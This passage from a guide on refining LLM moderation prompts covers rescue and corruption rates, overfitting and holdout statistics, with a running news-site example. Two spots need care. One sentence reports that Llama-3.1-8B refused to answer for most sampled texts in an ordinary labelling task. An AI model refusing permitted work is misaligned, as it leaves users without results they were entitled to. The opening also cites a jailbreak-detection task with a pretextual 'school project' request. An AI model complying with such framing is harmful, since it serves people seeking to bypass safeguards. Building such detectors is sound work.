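An optimiser can also fit a prompt too closely to a single error. In another of Pryzant and colleagues' tasks, the model had to detect attempts to get around an AI system's rules. It missed a request for common child grooming techniques, supposedly for a school project, and the optimiser proposed a prompt that detected messages about child grooming. That edit would fix the error but make the prompt unsuitable for most other messages. The selection step is meant to discard such candidates, but it can only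 do so if the labelled data includes cases they get wrong.

### Calculating the net gain

Suppose the news site revises its prompt, and the new version corrects 10 of the 30 errors but changes 6 of the 170 correct labels to wrong ones. The rescue rate R is the share of the first prompt's errors that the revision corrects, here 10 / 30 = 33.3 percent. The corruption rate C is the share of the first prompt's correct labels that the revision makes wrong, here 6 / 170 = 3.5 percent.

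If e is the first prompt's error rate, a share e × R of all comments goes from wrong to right, and a share (1 − e) × C goes from right to wrong. The change in accuracy is therefore

net gain = e × R − (1 − e) × C

For the news site, this is 0.15 × 0.333 − 0.85 × 0.035 = 0.05 − 0.03 = 0.02. Accuracy rises from 0.85 to 0.87, although chance could produce a gain this small. Sixteen labels changed, for a net gain of four correct ones. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), which tracks each item across revisions, calls the total change "churn" and measures it separately from the gain.

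Setting the net gain to zero gives the break-even corruption rate:

C = e × R / (1 − e) = 0.15 × 0.333 / 0.85 = 5.9 percent

If the revision broke more than 5.9 percent of the correct labels, or 10 comments, it would do more harm than good. The limit becomes tighter as the first prompt gets better:

| First prompt's error rate | Break-even corruption rate if the revision fixes a third of the errors |
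|---|---|
| 30% | 14.3% |
| 15% | 5.9% |
| 5% | 1.8% |

The more accurate a prompt already is, the fewer errors a revision can fix and the more correct labels it can break. *StraGo* (2024) reports a case from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The first prompt answered 77.8 percent correctly (913 right, 260 wrong). Revising it with ProTeGi fixed 90 errors, a rescue rate of 35 percent, but broke 95 correct answers, so accuracy fell slightly. StraGo's optimiser fixed only 70 errors but broke 41 correct answers, which raised accuracy to about 80.3 percent. One difference is that StraGo's method also learns from examples the prompt already gets right, which probably discourages edits that break them.

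Accuracy alone can still hide the cost. The following three revisions all fix 10 of the news site's errors and break 6 correct labels:

| Errors fixed | Correct labels broken | Accuracy | Recall | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 wrongful flags | 6 insults no longer flagged | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 5 wrongful flags, 5 missed insults | 3 insults no longer flagged, 3 new wrongful flags | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
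| 10 missed insults | 6 new wrongful flags | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Kappa stayed at 0.57 after the first revision because the model mainly became more lenient. The site should therefore list the corrected and newly wrong labels by type, and read the newly wrong ones before accepting an edit.

The news site also has to choose which version to compare each revision with. *Learning from Prompt itself* (2026) measures the share of items that each revision breaks relative to the previous one, and its optimiser takes protective action if that share stays too high for several rounds. This catches sudden damage but can miss small losses that add up over many rounds. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) warns of this gradual drift and recommends recording the reason for every edit and running the full set of tests before using a new version. The site would therefore run each revision on all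 200 comments and compare the labels with those from both the previous version and the first prompt.

### Rescue and corruption in nine models

In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) measured these rates for toxicity and hate speech. They tested nine models on five main data sets: tweets labelled for hate speech, tweets labelled for offensive language, online game chat, comments on Fox News stories, and comments from the Jigsaw toxicity collection. Each model labelled 1,000 texts per data set at temperature 0 and output a confidence score from 0 to 100.

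The zero-shot prompt gave only the name of the category, such as "toxic". Other prompts added the data set's own definition, four random examples balanced between the two labels, or both. In two other versions, DSPy selected the examples from a pool of 100 labelled texts. The last group of prompts used definitions from other data sets. The table shows averages for all nine models. AUC is the chance that a model gives a random violation a higher score than a random acceptable text.

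| Prompt | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Category name only (zero-shot) | 80.3% | 0.868 |
| Correct definition | 82.0% | 0.864 |
| Four random examples | 81.5% | 0.874 |
| Correct definition and four random examples | 81.6% | 0.874 |
| Examples selected by DSPy | 80.2% | 0.865 |
| Correct definition and examples selected by DSPy | 81.5% | 0.872 |
| Definitions from other data sets | 80.0% | 0.849 |

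The correct definition raised average accuracy by 1.7 points. Eight of the nine models improved, by up to 3.4 points, while Qwen-2.5-72B lost 1.1. Casanova and colleagues give a gain of 2.2 points in their text, which matches the average for the six models in their main statistical analysis. Average AUC didn't rise, mainly because Mistral-7B got much worse at ranking comments. Without that model, average AUC rose from about 0.869 to 0.874. Some of the accuracy gain may therefore come from a change in strictness, which the site could also get by moving the cut-off.

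DSPy's selected examples did worse on average than four random ones, and six of the nine models did worse with them. Compared with the zero-shot prompt, accuracy fell from 76.7 to 72.3 percent for Llama-3.1-8B and from 80.5 to 77.5 percent for Llama-3.3-70B, while GPT-4o-mini gained 2.8 points. DSPy also used a different prompt layout, which may explain part of the difference. Either way, a site that runs an optimiser should compare the optimised prompt with its original prompt and with one that uses a few random examples.

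Overall, the revised prompts corrected 34.8 percent of the zero-shot errors. The rate ranged from 27.8 percent for Qwen-2.5-72B to 44.2 percent for Mistral-Small-24B, and larger models were not consistently easier to correct. On another collection of comments, designed to reduce bias in the labels about identity groups, the revised prompts corrected at most 38.2 percent of any model's zero-shot errors.

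The 34.8 percent needs some care, because it pools useful revisions with the borrowed definitions, which account for at least half of the prompt types. A separate estimate for the correct definition follows from two other figures. It changed 11.3 percent of the labels and raised accuracy by 1.7 points. With only two labels, every change either fixes an error or causes one, so

fixed + broken = 11.3 and fixed − broken = 1.7

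which gives 6.5 percent fixed and 4.8 percent broken. Since 19.7 percent of the zero-shot labels were wrong, the rescue rate was about 33 percent and the corruption rate about 6 percent. In 1,000 comments, the correct definition fixed about 65 labels and broke 48. The low overall rescue rate is therefore not just a result of including bad definitions.

### Errors that resist correction

Confident errors were harder to fix. The revised prompts corrected 51.8 percent of errors made with a confidence of 60 to 70, but only 20.8 percent of those above 90. Casanova and colleagues call this "decision stickiness". The correction rate also fell at very low confidence, because many of those texts were fragments of game chat, such as "noob" or "bot", that nobody could judge without the rest of the conversation.

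The researchers also tried correcting six of the models over several turns. They took 100 errors for each model and data set. They first showed the model labelled examples, then added the correct definition, and finally asked it to reconsider. At each turn, the model also received its earlier answers and confidence scores.

| After turn | All errors corrected | Errors above 90 confidence corrected |
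|---|---|---|
| 1: examples | 7.5% | 2.0% |
| 2: definition | 16.3% | 7.1% |
| 3: request to reconsider | 18.7% | 8.5% |

Three attempts in one conversation corrected fewer errors than a single new prompt in the main experiment. The earlier answers may have made the models more likely to repeat themselves, so the news site should start a new conversation whenever it tests a revised prompt. The test included only comments the models had got wrong, so it can't show how many correct answers three attempts would have made wrong. The results for Llama-3.1-8B also exclude almost 79 percent of its sampled texts because the model refused to answer.

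Some errors may persist because the model has already learned its own meaning of "toxic". *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) gives the example "you are awful at this". A gaming site might call this toxic because it insults another player, but it isn't hate speech because it doesn't target a protected group.

To test this explanation, they asked each model to describe the concept in its own words and used text-comparison software to measure how closely the description matched the data set's definition. Across 54 pairs of models and data sets, models with closer descriptions tended to be more accurate on the same data set (partial correlation 0.41, 95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.62). The ability to reproduce the texts from memory was not associated with higher accuracy. The correlation doesn't prove that a mismatch in meaning causes the errors,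 but the news site could use the same question to compare models. If one model describes an insult as an attack on a person and another includes harsh criticism of plans, the first is probably easier to use with this policy.

### Definitions that steer the model the wrong way

Models can respond to changes in their instructions even when some errors persist. When Casanova and colleagues replaced the correct definition with one from another data set, the models changed how much they flagged. The narrow definitions below count only attacks on people for characteristics such as race or gender, while the broad ones also count general rudeness. The confidence and change figures are averages.

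| Definition in the prompt | Accuracy | Labels changed from zero-shot | Bias towards flagging, in points | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct for the data set | 82.0% | 11.3% | reference | 88.1 |
| Fox News hate speech (narrow) | 82.6% | 17.5% | −7.2 | 90.6 |
| Twitter hate speech (narrow) | 78.5% | 23.1% | −12.1 | 88.1 |
| GameTox toxicity (medium) | 79.6% | 15.4% | +0.5 | 86.5 |
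| OLID offensive language (medium) | 81.9% | 10.9% | +5.1 | 89.1 |
| General toxicity (broad) | 81.1% | 9.2% | +8.8 | 85.0 |
| Gaming toxicity (broad) | 76.4% | 13.3% | +13.1 | 88.5 |

Confidence scores did not show when a definition was wrong. They averaged 87.0 without a definition and stayed between 85.0 and 90.6 with all the borrowed ones. The scores reflected the models' certainty under the instructions they were given, and nothing in those instructions indicated that the site wanted a different policy. If the news site accidentally narrows its insult rule to cover only protected groups, high confidence scores will not reveal the mistake.

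Casanova and colleagues note that the Fox News definition did slightly better on average than the correct ones. That comparison is unreliable because each borrowed definition's average leaves out the data set the definition came from. Fox News comments were among the hardest texts, so leaving them out probably raised that definition's average. It is safer to compare results within one data set. On the Fox News comments, accuracy ranged from 61.6 percent with the gaming definition to 78.4 percent with the Twitter one.

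With the Twitter hate speech definition, Mistral-Small-24B, the most responsive model, corrected 73.7 percent of its zero-shot errors but changed 21.0 percent of its correct labels to incorrect ones. At its average zero-shot error rate of 22 percent, the two effects cancel out, because each changes about 16 percent of all labels (0.22 × 0.737 and 0.78 × 0.210). If the site checked only the old errors, it would overestimate the benefit of the definition.

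### When revision does help

Casanova and colleagues tested a set of standard additions to the prompt. They did not read each model's errors and rewrite the policy in response, as the news site would. The site's first prompt is also better than their starting prompt because it already includes a definition and two examples. Their rescue rate is therefore a useful warning, but it can't reliably predict the site's results.

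There is also good evidence that extra information can help a lot. When Casanova and colleagues moved on to irony and subjectivity, a few examples raised average accuracy from 65.1 to 78.8 percent and corrected 45.0 percent of the errors. In the main experiment, their analysis suggests that correct definitions helped most on news comments. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) tested a system that researches a topic on the web and drafts a moderation policy from a short starting description. The drafted policies raised average F1 over that description alone, from 0.752 to 0.792 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.810 to 0.831 for Qwen2.5 7B. Scores improved most for violence, harassment and self-harm, and changed by no more than 0.01 for sexual content, which the short description already covered well.

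The nine models in the Casanova experiment date from 2023 to early 2025, and newer ones might follow a revised policy better. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) supports this view. Three people and 13 models labelled the same texts from a political science study before and after the researchers revised the instructions with clearer definitions, explicit exclusions and rules for mixed cases. Agreement among the people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models also agreed more with the people, and several reached 0.54 to 0.64, close to the human level. Two older small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, agreed less with them.

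This is the best result for refinement in any of these experiments, and it depended on also fixing the instructions given to people. So if the insult rule is vague, the news site should rewrite it for both its moderators and the model.

Optimisers have had mixed results with newer models, mostly on tasks far from moderation:

| Source | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Compile as Hypothesis* (2026) | Four types of optimiser on strong reasoning models, five outside benchmarks | No gain |
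| *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) | Six optimisers on eight models solving chess puzzles | Some significant gains, but DSPy's MIPROv2 optimiser scored below the original prompt more often than not |
| *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) | About 20,000 records of optimised prompts, questions and results | The same kinds of edit helped some tasks and harmed others |

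A strong model may already do what a better-worded prompt would tell it to do, and rewording can't supply facts the model lacks. Revision may help more with a local moderation policy, because the model can get the site's own exceptions only from the prompt.

An optimiser can also damage parts of the prompt that its score doesn't cover. Han and Kim (2026), in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, ran three optimisers on question-answering and instruction-following tasks. On one task, HotpotQA, the share of exactly correct answers rose by 21 to 34 points, but many replies no longer contained valid citations. The optimised prompts had led the model to reason before giving its answer in the required format, and 14 to 47 percent of the replies reached the 200-token limit before giving an answer. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens solved the problem. If the news site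 uses an optimiser, it should score the replies with the same program and length limit it will use for real comments.

### Keeping people in charge of the edits

An optimiser depends on its labels and can't identify which errors matter most to a moderator. *Promptimizer* (Wang, Yurechko and Zhang, 2025) describes a tool that lets people guide the process. The tool groups similar errors and suggests possible causes. Users can choose a group or a single error, correct the explanation and pick from several proposed edits, each of which adds or changes one rule about what to catch or leave alone. Puffin, a version for YouTube creators, also estimates how many mistakes each edit would fix and how many it would introduce, so users see both terms of the net-gain formula before they choose.

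In an experiment, 16 social media users created filters for political hate speech or for comments about food culture. They gave the tool 20 labelled comments to start with, used 80 more to look for mistakes, and labelled another 100 for testing. Each person then used the tool to revise their filter three times. For comparison, ProTeGi revised the same starting filter for three rounds without help.

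User-led revision raised the filters' F1 from 0.57 to 0.64, and automatic revision reached a similar 0.63. (The paper labels these figures as accuracy, but its accuracy and F1 columns seem to be swapped, because the values listed as F1 exceed the average of precision and recall, which is impossible for F1.) All 16 participants still preferred to guide the revisions. They found the resulting prompts easier to understand and could decide whether to reduce wrongful flags or missed comments, although they found the work mentally demanding.

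They also believed that their revisions had improved the filters more than the test scores suggest. Wang and colleagues say the participants may have fixed the errors they cared about most, which a test of 100 comments could miss, or may have been impressed by their own effort and a few memorable successes. The news site's policy writer could make the same mistake, so it is worth calculating rescue and corruption rates even when a new prompt feels much better.

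Some participants changed their labels while revising. One realised that he shouldn't have marked a comment for removal, whereas the automatic optimiser kept working towards the old label. Correcting a mistaken label is useful, but it also raises agreement without any change in the model's judgements. If the news site's moderators change their minds about some of the 200 comments, the site should rescore both the old and new prompts against the corrected labels. Otherwise, it will credit the new wording with an improvement that came from relabelling.

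In a three-week trial, ten YouTube creators used Puffin on their own channels and made 41 filters, 23 of them for moderation. They generally found the filters easy to revise, and six wanted to keep using the tool. The trial had no comparison group, so it can't show how much the revisions improved the filters. Better wording couldn't fix some errors. Filters for irrelevant comments worked poorly because the model had no information about the video, and a filter for personal attacks on one creator also caught two viewers insulting each other because it couldn't identify the target of an insult.

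## How tuning on a small labelled set misleads, and how to prevent it

The news site calculates its rescue and corruption rates on the same 200 comments that it reads while revising the prompt. Its score on those comments can rise for reasons that won't help with new ones. The site may keep a prompt that scored well by chance, its edits may fit individual comments, or its moderators may gradually start to judge comments as the model does.

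### The luckiest of twenty prompts

Suppose a prompt would label 85 percent of all the site's comments correctly. On any 200 of them, its score will be somewhat higher or lower, depending on which comments the sample contains. The standard error gives the typical size of this difference:

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 200) = 0.025, or 2.5 points

Suppose the site tries 20 prompts that are all equally good and keeps the one with the highest score. The highest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 1.87 standard errors above the mean. The winner therefore looks about 4.7 points better than it is, an error statisticians call the winner's curse, and on new comments its score drops back to 85 percent.

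The errors of 20 similar prompts won't be independent, because the model will misjudge many of the same comments with every prompt. If the correlation between the prompts' errors is r, the part of the winning prompt's score that is due to luck is multiplied by √(1 − r). At a correlation of 0.75, two of these prompts would disagree, one right and the other wrong, on about 13 of the 200 comments, compared with 51 if their errors were independent. The site's revision that fixed ten errors and caused six changed 16 labels, which is close to 13, so 0.75 is a reasonable guess for small edits.

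| Equally good prompts tried | Winner's luck, independent errors | Winner's luck, correlation 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 points | 0.7 points |
| 5 | 2.9 points | 1.5 points |
| 20 | 4.7 points | 2.4 points |
| 50 | 5.7 points | 2.8 points |

For the news site, 2.4 points of accuracy corresponds to roughly 0.07 of kappa, so its measured kappa could rise from 0.57 to 0.64 even if it hadn't found a better prompt. Luck matters less if one prompt really is much better than the others, because that prompt will usually get the highest score anyway.

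Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, estimated how much luck could contribute to score gains in real optimiser runs. They used two optimisers, GEPA and SkillOpt, to improve instructions for the model DeepSeek V4 Flash on general-knowledge questions (HotpotQA) and mathematics problems (MATH-500). For each run, they took the difference in score between the chosen prompt and the original on each item, subtracted the average gain, and flipped the signs at random to simulate a prompt no better than the original. They simulated as many of these prompts as the optimiser had tried, kept the best one, and repeated this 20,000 times.

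| Run | Prompts tried | Items | Median gain from luck alone | Gain during selection | Gain on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, HotpotQA | 9 | 100 | 2.6 | 1.3 | −0.8 |
| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | 20 | 100 | 5.9 | 0.8 | −6.2 |
| SkillOpt, MATH-500 | 20 | 50 | 6.2 | 6.0 | 0.4 |
| GEPA, MATH-500 | 3 | 100 | 1.9 | 6.0 | 4.4 |

Only the last gain was larger than luck would normally produce, and only that gain clearly carried over to the test set. Four runs are too few to establish a rule, and the simulation doesn't account for the similarity between successive prompts. Even a large gain can disappear. With a second model, SkillOpt gained almost 16 points during selection but lost 3 on the test set.

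Scores on very small sets may not even rank prompts correctly. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts each got 16 of 24 development examples right, but their scores on 120 new examples differed by more than 8 points. *Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users* (2026) compared nine variants of a prompt. The variant with the highest score during selection, 87 percent, scored 75.5 percent on the test set, below the median.

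### Rules that fit a single comment

Even a prompt that nobody has edited can score too high by luck. Edits can also fit a prompt to single errors, as in ProTeGi's prompt about child grooming. Suppose the news site's model misses "Back to your caves, bus people", and the site adds the rule "Comparing bus passengers to cave dwellers is an insult." The rule fixes one comment in 200, so accuracy rises by half a percentage point. Ten such rules would add five points, but they might never apply to another comment.

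*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* tests how large this effect can get when the task is to decide whether a statement counts as hearsay under US law. The optimiser's revisions raised the number of correct answers on 64 test questions from 44 to 47 when it had no access to those questions, and to 61 when it received them as feedback. This was a single run, but the difference is far too large to explain by luck.

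Searching a prompt for copied text can't rule out overfitting, because the search misses paraphrases and a prompt can fit its tuning data without copying anything. In the main experiments, the researchers told the optimiser not to reuse the scenario of any question it had seen, then looked for eight-word sequences that appeared in both the prompt and the data. They found none in 16 of 19 prompts, and only stock phrases in the other three. Yet one optimised hearsay prompt, a sensible six-step procedure, raised the score on 25 validation questions from 19 to 24, but on 49 test questions only from 35 to 36.

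*TextReg* (2026) describes how overfitted prompts tend to get longer and collect narrow instructions, so both are warning signs. The news site can check a rule that seems too narrow by deleting it and running the prompt again. If only the label on the comment that inspired the rule changes, the site should replace the rule with a more general one or leave it out. It can also ask a colleague to invent new comments that the rule should catch. If the colleague can only think of variations on the original comment, the rule is too narrow.

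### Moderators who adapt to the model

Human labels can also move towards the model's. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) calls this kind of movement "criteria drift". Nine people who build software with language models graded a model's attempts to extract the names of well-known people and other entities from tweets, and wrote tests for the quality of its output. Five wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of mistakes, and the same five also reinterpreted existing criteria to suit what the model did. Two of them began by rejecting any answer that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing how often this happened, they wanted to accept answers in which *most* items were proper nouns.

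Some of these changes are useful corrections, but *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises the question of whether people are improving their criteria or just reacting to the particular outputs they saw.

The refinement loop makes moderators' judgements more likely to drift towards the model's, because moderators normally reconsider only the comments on which they and the model disagree. With the first prompt, the model agrees with the moderators on 170 of the 200 comments. If they look again at the other 30 and side with the model on 8, accuracy rises from 0.85 to 0.89 even though the prompt hasn't changed. If they also reread the 170, they might change their minds about 5 of those, and accuracy would then be only 0.865.

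To prevent this, the site can mix disputed comments with undisputed ones, hide the model's labels and give the mixture to a moderator who has not read the model's explanations. If this moderator applies the revised policy and reaches the new labels, the change is probably a real clarification. The site should label its test comments before anyone sees the model's output for them. If the policy changes later, moderators should relabel all the test comments in the same blind way.

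### Is a net gain of four labels real?

The site's revised prompt fixed ten errors and introduced six. McNemar's test estimates how likely chance is to produce a split at least this uneven. It ignores the 184 comments that both prompts got right or both got wrong, because they can't show which prompt is better. If the prompts are equally good, each of the other 16 comments is as likely to favour the old prompt as the new one.

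The exact version of the test adds up the probabilities of all results at least as lopsided as the one observed. Sixteen tosses can fall in 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways, and 14,893 of these give ten or more heads. Counting ten or more tails as well gives

p = 2 × 14,893 / 65,536 = 0.45

Two equally good prompts would therefore produce a split at least as uneven as 10 to 6 almost half the time (p = 0.45). With 16 changed labels, it would take a split of at least 13 to 3 to meet the conventional threshold for statistical significance, p below 0.05. The revision may still be an improvement, but 200 comments are too few to tell.

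How many comments would settle it depends on the size of the true gain and on how many labels change. Suppose the revision really does fix 5 percent of labels and break 3 percent, for a gain of 2 points. If the site wants an 80 percent chance of getting a significant result (a "power" of 80 percent), it needs about

n = (1.96 × √c + 0.84 × √(c − g²))² / g²

comments, where c is the share of labels that change between right and wrong and g is the gain. With c = 0.08 and g = 0.02, n is about 1,570.

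| True gain | Labels that change | Comments needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8% | 6,280 |
| 2 points | 8% | 1,570 |
| 2 points | 2% (all of them corrections) | 390 |
| 5 points | 8% | 250 |

For the same net gain, an edit that makes few correct labels wrong is much easier to confirm than one that changes many labels in both directions. If the site tested each prompt on a separate sample instead of the same comments, it would need about 4,700 comments per prompt to detect the 2-point gain.

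Even a very low p on the tuning set would be weak evidence of improvement. The coin-toss assumption fails if someone wrote the revision to fix the errors in that set, or if the site tried many revisions and tested only the best. With 20 independent comparisons of equally good prompts, the chance that at least one looks significant can be as high as 64 percent. McNemar's test is valid when the site first chooses two prompts and then compares them on comments it did not use to choose them.

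### A guarantee for prompts fixed in advance

Instead of testing one difference, the site might want a guarantee that none of its scores is far wrong. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from a standard result of this kind in their work on machine-learning competitions. For one prompt, the probability that its score on n random comments differs from its true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2ε²n). For k prompts, the probability that any score is that far out is at most k times as large. Setting this equal to an acceptable failure probability d and solving for ε gives the uniform bound:

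ε = √(ln(2k/d) / (2n))

If the site tests 20 prompts on 200 labelled comments, it can be 95 percent sure that all 20 scores are within 13 points of their true values. With 2,000 comments, that margin shrinks to 4 points.

| Prompts fixed in advance | Margin with 200 comments | Margin with 2,000 comments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6 points | 3.0 points |
| 20 | 12.9 points | 4.1 points |
| 1,000 | 16.3 points | 5.1 points |

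These margins are conservative because they hold for any true accuracy. Trying more prompts widens them only slightly, since k appears only inside a logarithm. But the formula assumes that the site wrote all k prompts before seeing any results on these comments.

In the refinement loop, each new prompt depends on earlier results. Suppose the site tests 20 prompts in turn and learns after each test only whether the prompt beat the best so far. Different sequences of results could have led it to write more than a million different prompts (2²⁰ − 1). The guarantee has to cover every prompt the site could have written, which widens the margin on 200 comments from 13 points to 21. In practice the site learns much more, because it reads the list of errors. There are 2²⁰⁰ possible lists for 200 comments, so after a single revision the margin is 60 points, too wide to be useful. The true error will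 usually be far smaller, but the formula can no longer guarantee that.

### Reusing a test set

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that reusing a held-out set can badly mislead, even with a lot of data. They generated random labels and 10,000 unrelated random features, so no classifier could be expected to exceed 50 percent accuracy on fresh data. A simulated analyst chose 500 features that seemed to predict the label in both a training set and a held-out set of 10,000 examples each, and combined them into a classifier. Its accuracy was over 63 percent on both sets but about 50 percent on fresh data. Accuracy on the held-out set was inflated because the analyst had used that set to choose the features.

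Their remedy, called Thresholdout, puts a program between the analyst and the held-out data. For the news site, it would work like this:

1. The site submits a prompt, and the program calculates its accuracy on the tuning set and on the test set.
2. If the two are close, the program returns only the tuning score. The site learns that the prompt has not overfitted much, and almost nothing else about the test comments.
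3. If they are further apart than a threshold, the program returns the test score with a little random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

The program also adds noise to the threshold, so the site can't work out the exact test score by submitting slightly different prompts. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false result.

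The formal guarantee needs far more data than a news site will ever label. The theorem requires more than 20 million comments to check 20 prompts to within 5 points, with 95 percent confidence and a budget of five. Dwork and colleagues say the settings in their proof are not meant for direct use, and they used looser ones in the experiment.

Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, is easier to imitate. It reports a new score only if that score beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, explains that this is enough for many purposes because a developer mainly needs to know whether the latest version is better than the best so far. At the news site, a colleague could keep the test labels and answer only "at least three points better" or "no clear improvement". With a few hundred comments,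 this gives no useful guarantee, but it stops the site from pursuing half-point gains.

The danger also varies in practice. Blum and Hardt examined real entries to a competition hosted on the website Kaggle and found little overfitting, even though entrants could see their scores and try again. Kaggle limits how often people can submit and keeps part of the test data for a final ranking, which it reveals only when the competition ends.

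### Do short prompts overfit less?

Prompt refinement may be safer than these warnings suggest, because a prompt of a dozen ordinary words can store very little about individual examples, whereas training a model adjusts millions or billions of numbers, which can store a great deal. Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a guarantee in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*. They imagined an engineer who builds a prompt by trying every possible next word and keeping whichever works best on the training data. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^L possible prompts of L tokens. This number replaces k in the uniform bound, and because the guarantee covers every possible prompt of that length, it holds however the engineer chose the prompt.

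They got a tighter guarantee by using a language model to estimate how likely each prompt is as a piece of text, so a natural sentence counts as less of a risk than a strange string of words that happens to score well. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they could guarantee an error rate of at most 32 percent for an image classifier controlled by short prompts, and the actual rate was within 6 percentage points of that. The best comparable guarantee for a model with trained weights was an error rate of at most 93 percent.

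The argument is weaker for moderation, where prompts are longer and labels scarcer. The simple version of the bound, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, requires about 22,000 labelled comments to guarantee a 5-point margin for a 10-token prompt, and about 866,000 for a 400-token policy, a length OpenAI recommends for its moderation model. Judging prompts by how natural they are reduces these numbers, but not enough. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* applied that method to hate speech comments with 150 to 300 labelled examples. The best guarantee it obtained was an error rate below 47 percent, for a prompt with a test error of 11 percent.

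The same experiment shows that short prompts can still look better than they are. A one-sentence prompt tuned only for accuracy had an error rate of 8.7 percent on its tuning comments and 14.1 percent on the test set, almost the same as the 14.5 percent for a plain handwritten question. Tuning did no harm, but most of its apparent benefit disappeared on the test set.

Short prompts protect against memorised comments, because they have no room for rules that fit only individual comments, such as a rule about cave dwellers. They don't protect against the winner's curse, where the prompt with the best score is partly just lucky. That risk depends on how many prompts are tried and how many comments they are scored on, not on prompt length. Part of the gain from tuning is often real, though. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, edited prompts gained an average of 7.9 points in validation and 5.2 on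 the test set.

### Splitting the labels and testing once

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) recommends dividing labelled data into three parts before starting. The first two make up the tuning set, and the third is kept untouched as the test set.

| Part | Recommended share | With 200 comments | With 1,000 comments | Permitted use |
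|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | 10–20% | 40 | 200 | Read the errors and revise freely |
| Select | 40–60% | 100 | 500 | Compare a fixed list of prompts |
| Evaluate | 20–30% | 60 | 300 | Test the chosen prompt |

Two hundred comments are too few to divide in this way. A test set of 60 would contain about 12 insults and have a standard error of 4.6 points. The news site has also already read the model's errors on all 200, so it can now use them only for exploration. It would need to label 800 more for the other two parts, which would take one moderator just under seven hours at half a minute per comment.

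The split should be random, but comments from the same thread should stay together. Otherwise, one reader's insult could be in the exploration set and another reader's quotation of it in the test set. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) was stricter and tested its prompts on topics that had not come up during tuning. Any labelled examples in the news site's prompt must come from the exploration set.

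Cross-validation, a common way to get more use out of a small data set, doesn't remove the need for a split. It tests on each part of the data in turn. A trained classifier is retrained each time without the test part, but a finished prompt gives the same labels every time, apart from random variation, so the site learns nothing new. An optimiser could start again from scratch for each part, but a person can't do so after reading all the comments.

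During exploration, the site should log every prompt it tries, including the ones it abandons, with the date, the scores and the label for each comment. It can then count how many prompts it tried before choosing one. Without the log, it may remember only three serious candidates when it tried 25. The count should include an optimiser's candidates, which can number in the dozens after a few rounds.

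The site should also decide in advance when to stop. Fang and colleagues advise setting a target for agreement based on what the labels are for. If the moderators reach a kappa of 0.85 with one another, the site might stop at 0.75 or after ten rounds, whichever comes first. Without such a rule, people tend to stop when the score looks good, which is also when it is most likely to be high by chance. In the guide's own example, Krippendorff's alpha on ten student conversations rose from 0.22 with the first prompt to 0.89 after several revisions, around the level of the human experts. With so few conversations, a score like that is a reason to move on to selection, but it shouldn't be taken as an estimate of how the prompt will do on new data.

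The site then freezes a short list of prompts, including the original, and runs them all on the selection set. Because it wrote the prompts without looking at these comments, the uniform bound applies again. With five similar prompts and 500 comments, luck inflates the winning prompt's score by only about one point. If labels vary between runs, the site should run each prompt several times and average the scores. After seeing the results, it can choose a prompt but not edit one, because even a small correction would be based on the selection comments.

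Finally, the site runs the original and the chosen prompt once on the 300 test comments and compares them with McNemar's test. If the two prompts label 8 percent of the comments differently, that is 24 comments, and the chosen prompt must be right on at least 18 of them for its gain to be significant. The test can therefore confirm a gain of about four points, but will usually miss a gain of two. The site may still prefer the new prompt for its clearer rules, as long as it doesn't claim an improvement it hasn't shown. If the result is disappointing and the site revises the prompt again, the 300 comments become part of the tuning set, and the next version will need a newly labelled test set.

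## Testing the revised prompt on new comments

The news site's 300 test comments come from the same readers and months as the comments used for tuning. The model will also have to label next year's comments, and the site's owner may want to use the same prompt for a football forum. A good result on the test set doesn't guarantee that the prompt will work well on either.

| Test | What differs from the tuning comments | What a pass supports |
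|---|---|---|
| Same pool: unseen comments from the same site and months | Only the individual comments | The gain is not limited to the comments used for tuning |
| Later comments from the same site | Also the news, the vocabulary and some of the readers | The site can keep using the prompt until its next check |
| Another community, topic or language | Possibly everything, including the rules | The prompt is a reasonable starting point elsewhere |

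At each level, the site's operators need to know whether the revised prompt does better than the original and whether it does well enough to use. Some experiments test only one of these.

### Unseen comments from the same pool

In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, Pangakis and Wolken (2024) tested whether revised prompts perform well enough on new texts. They had GPT-4 repeat 27 labelling tasks from 11 data sets used in recent social science articles. The data sets weren't public, so GPT-4 was unlikely to have seen the labels in training. For each task, the researchers used the human annotators' instructions as the first prompt, had GPT-4 label 250 texts that humans had already labelled, and revised the prompt based on its errors. GPT-4 then used the revised prompt to label 1,000 other texts from the same data set.

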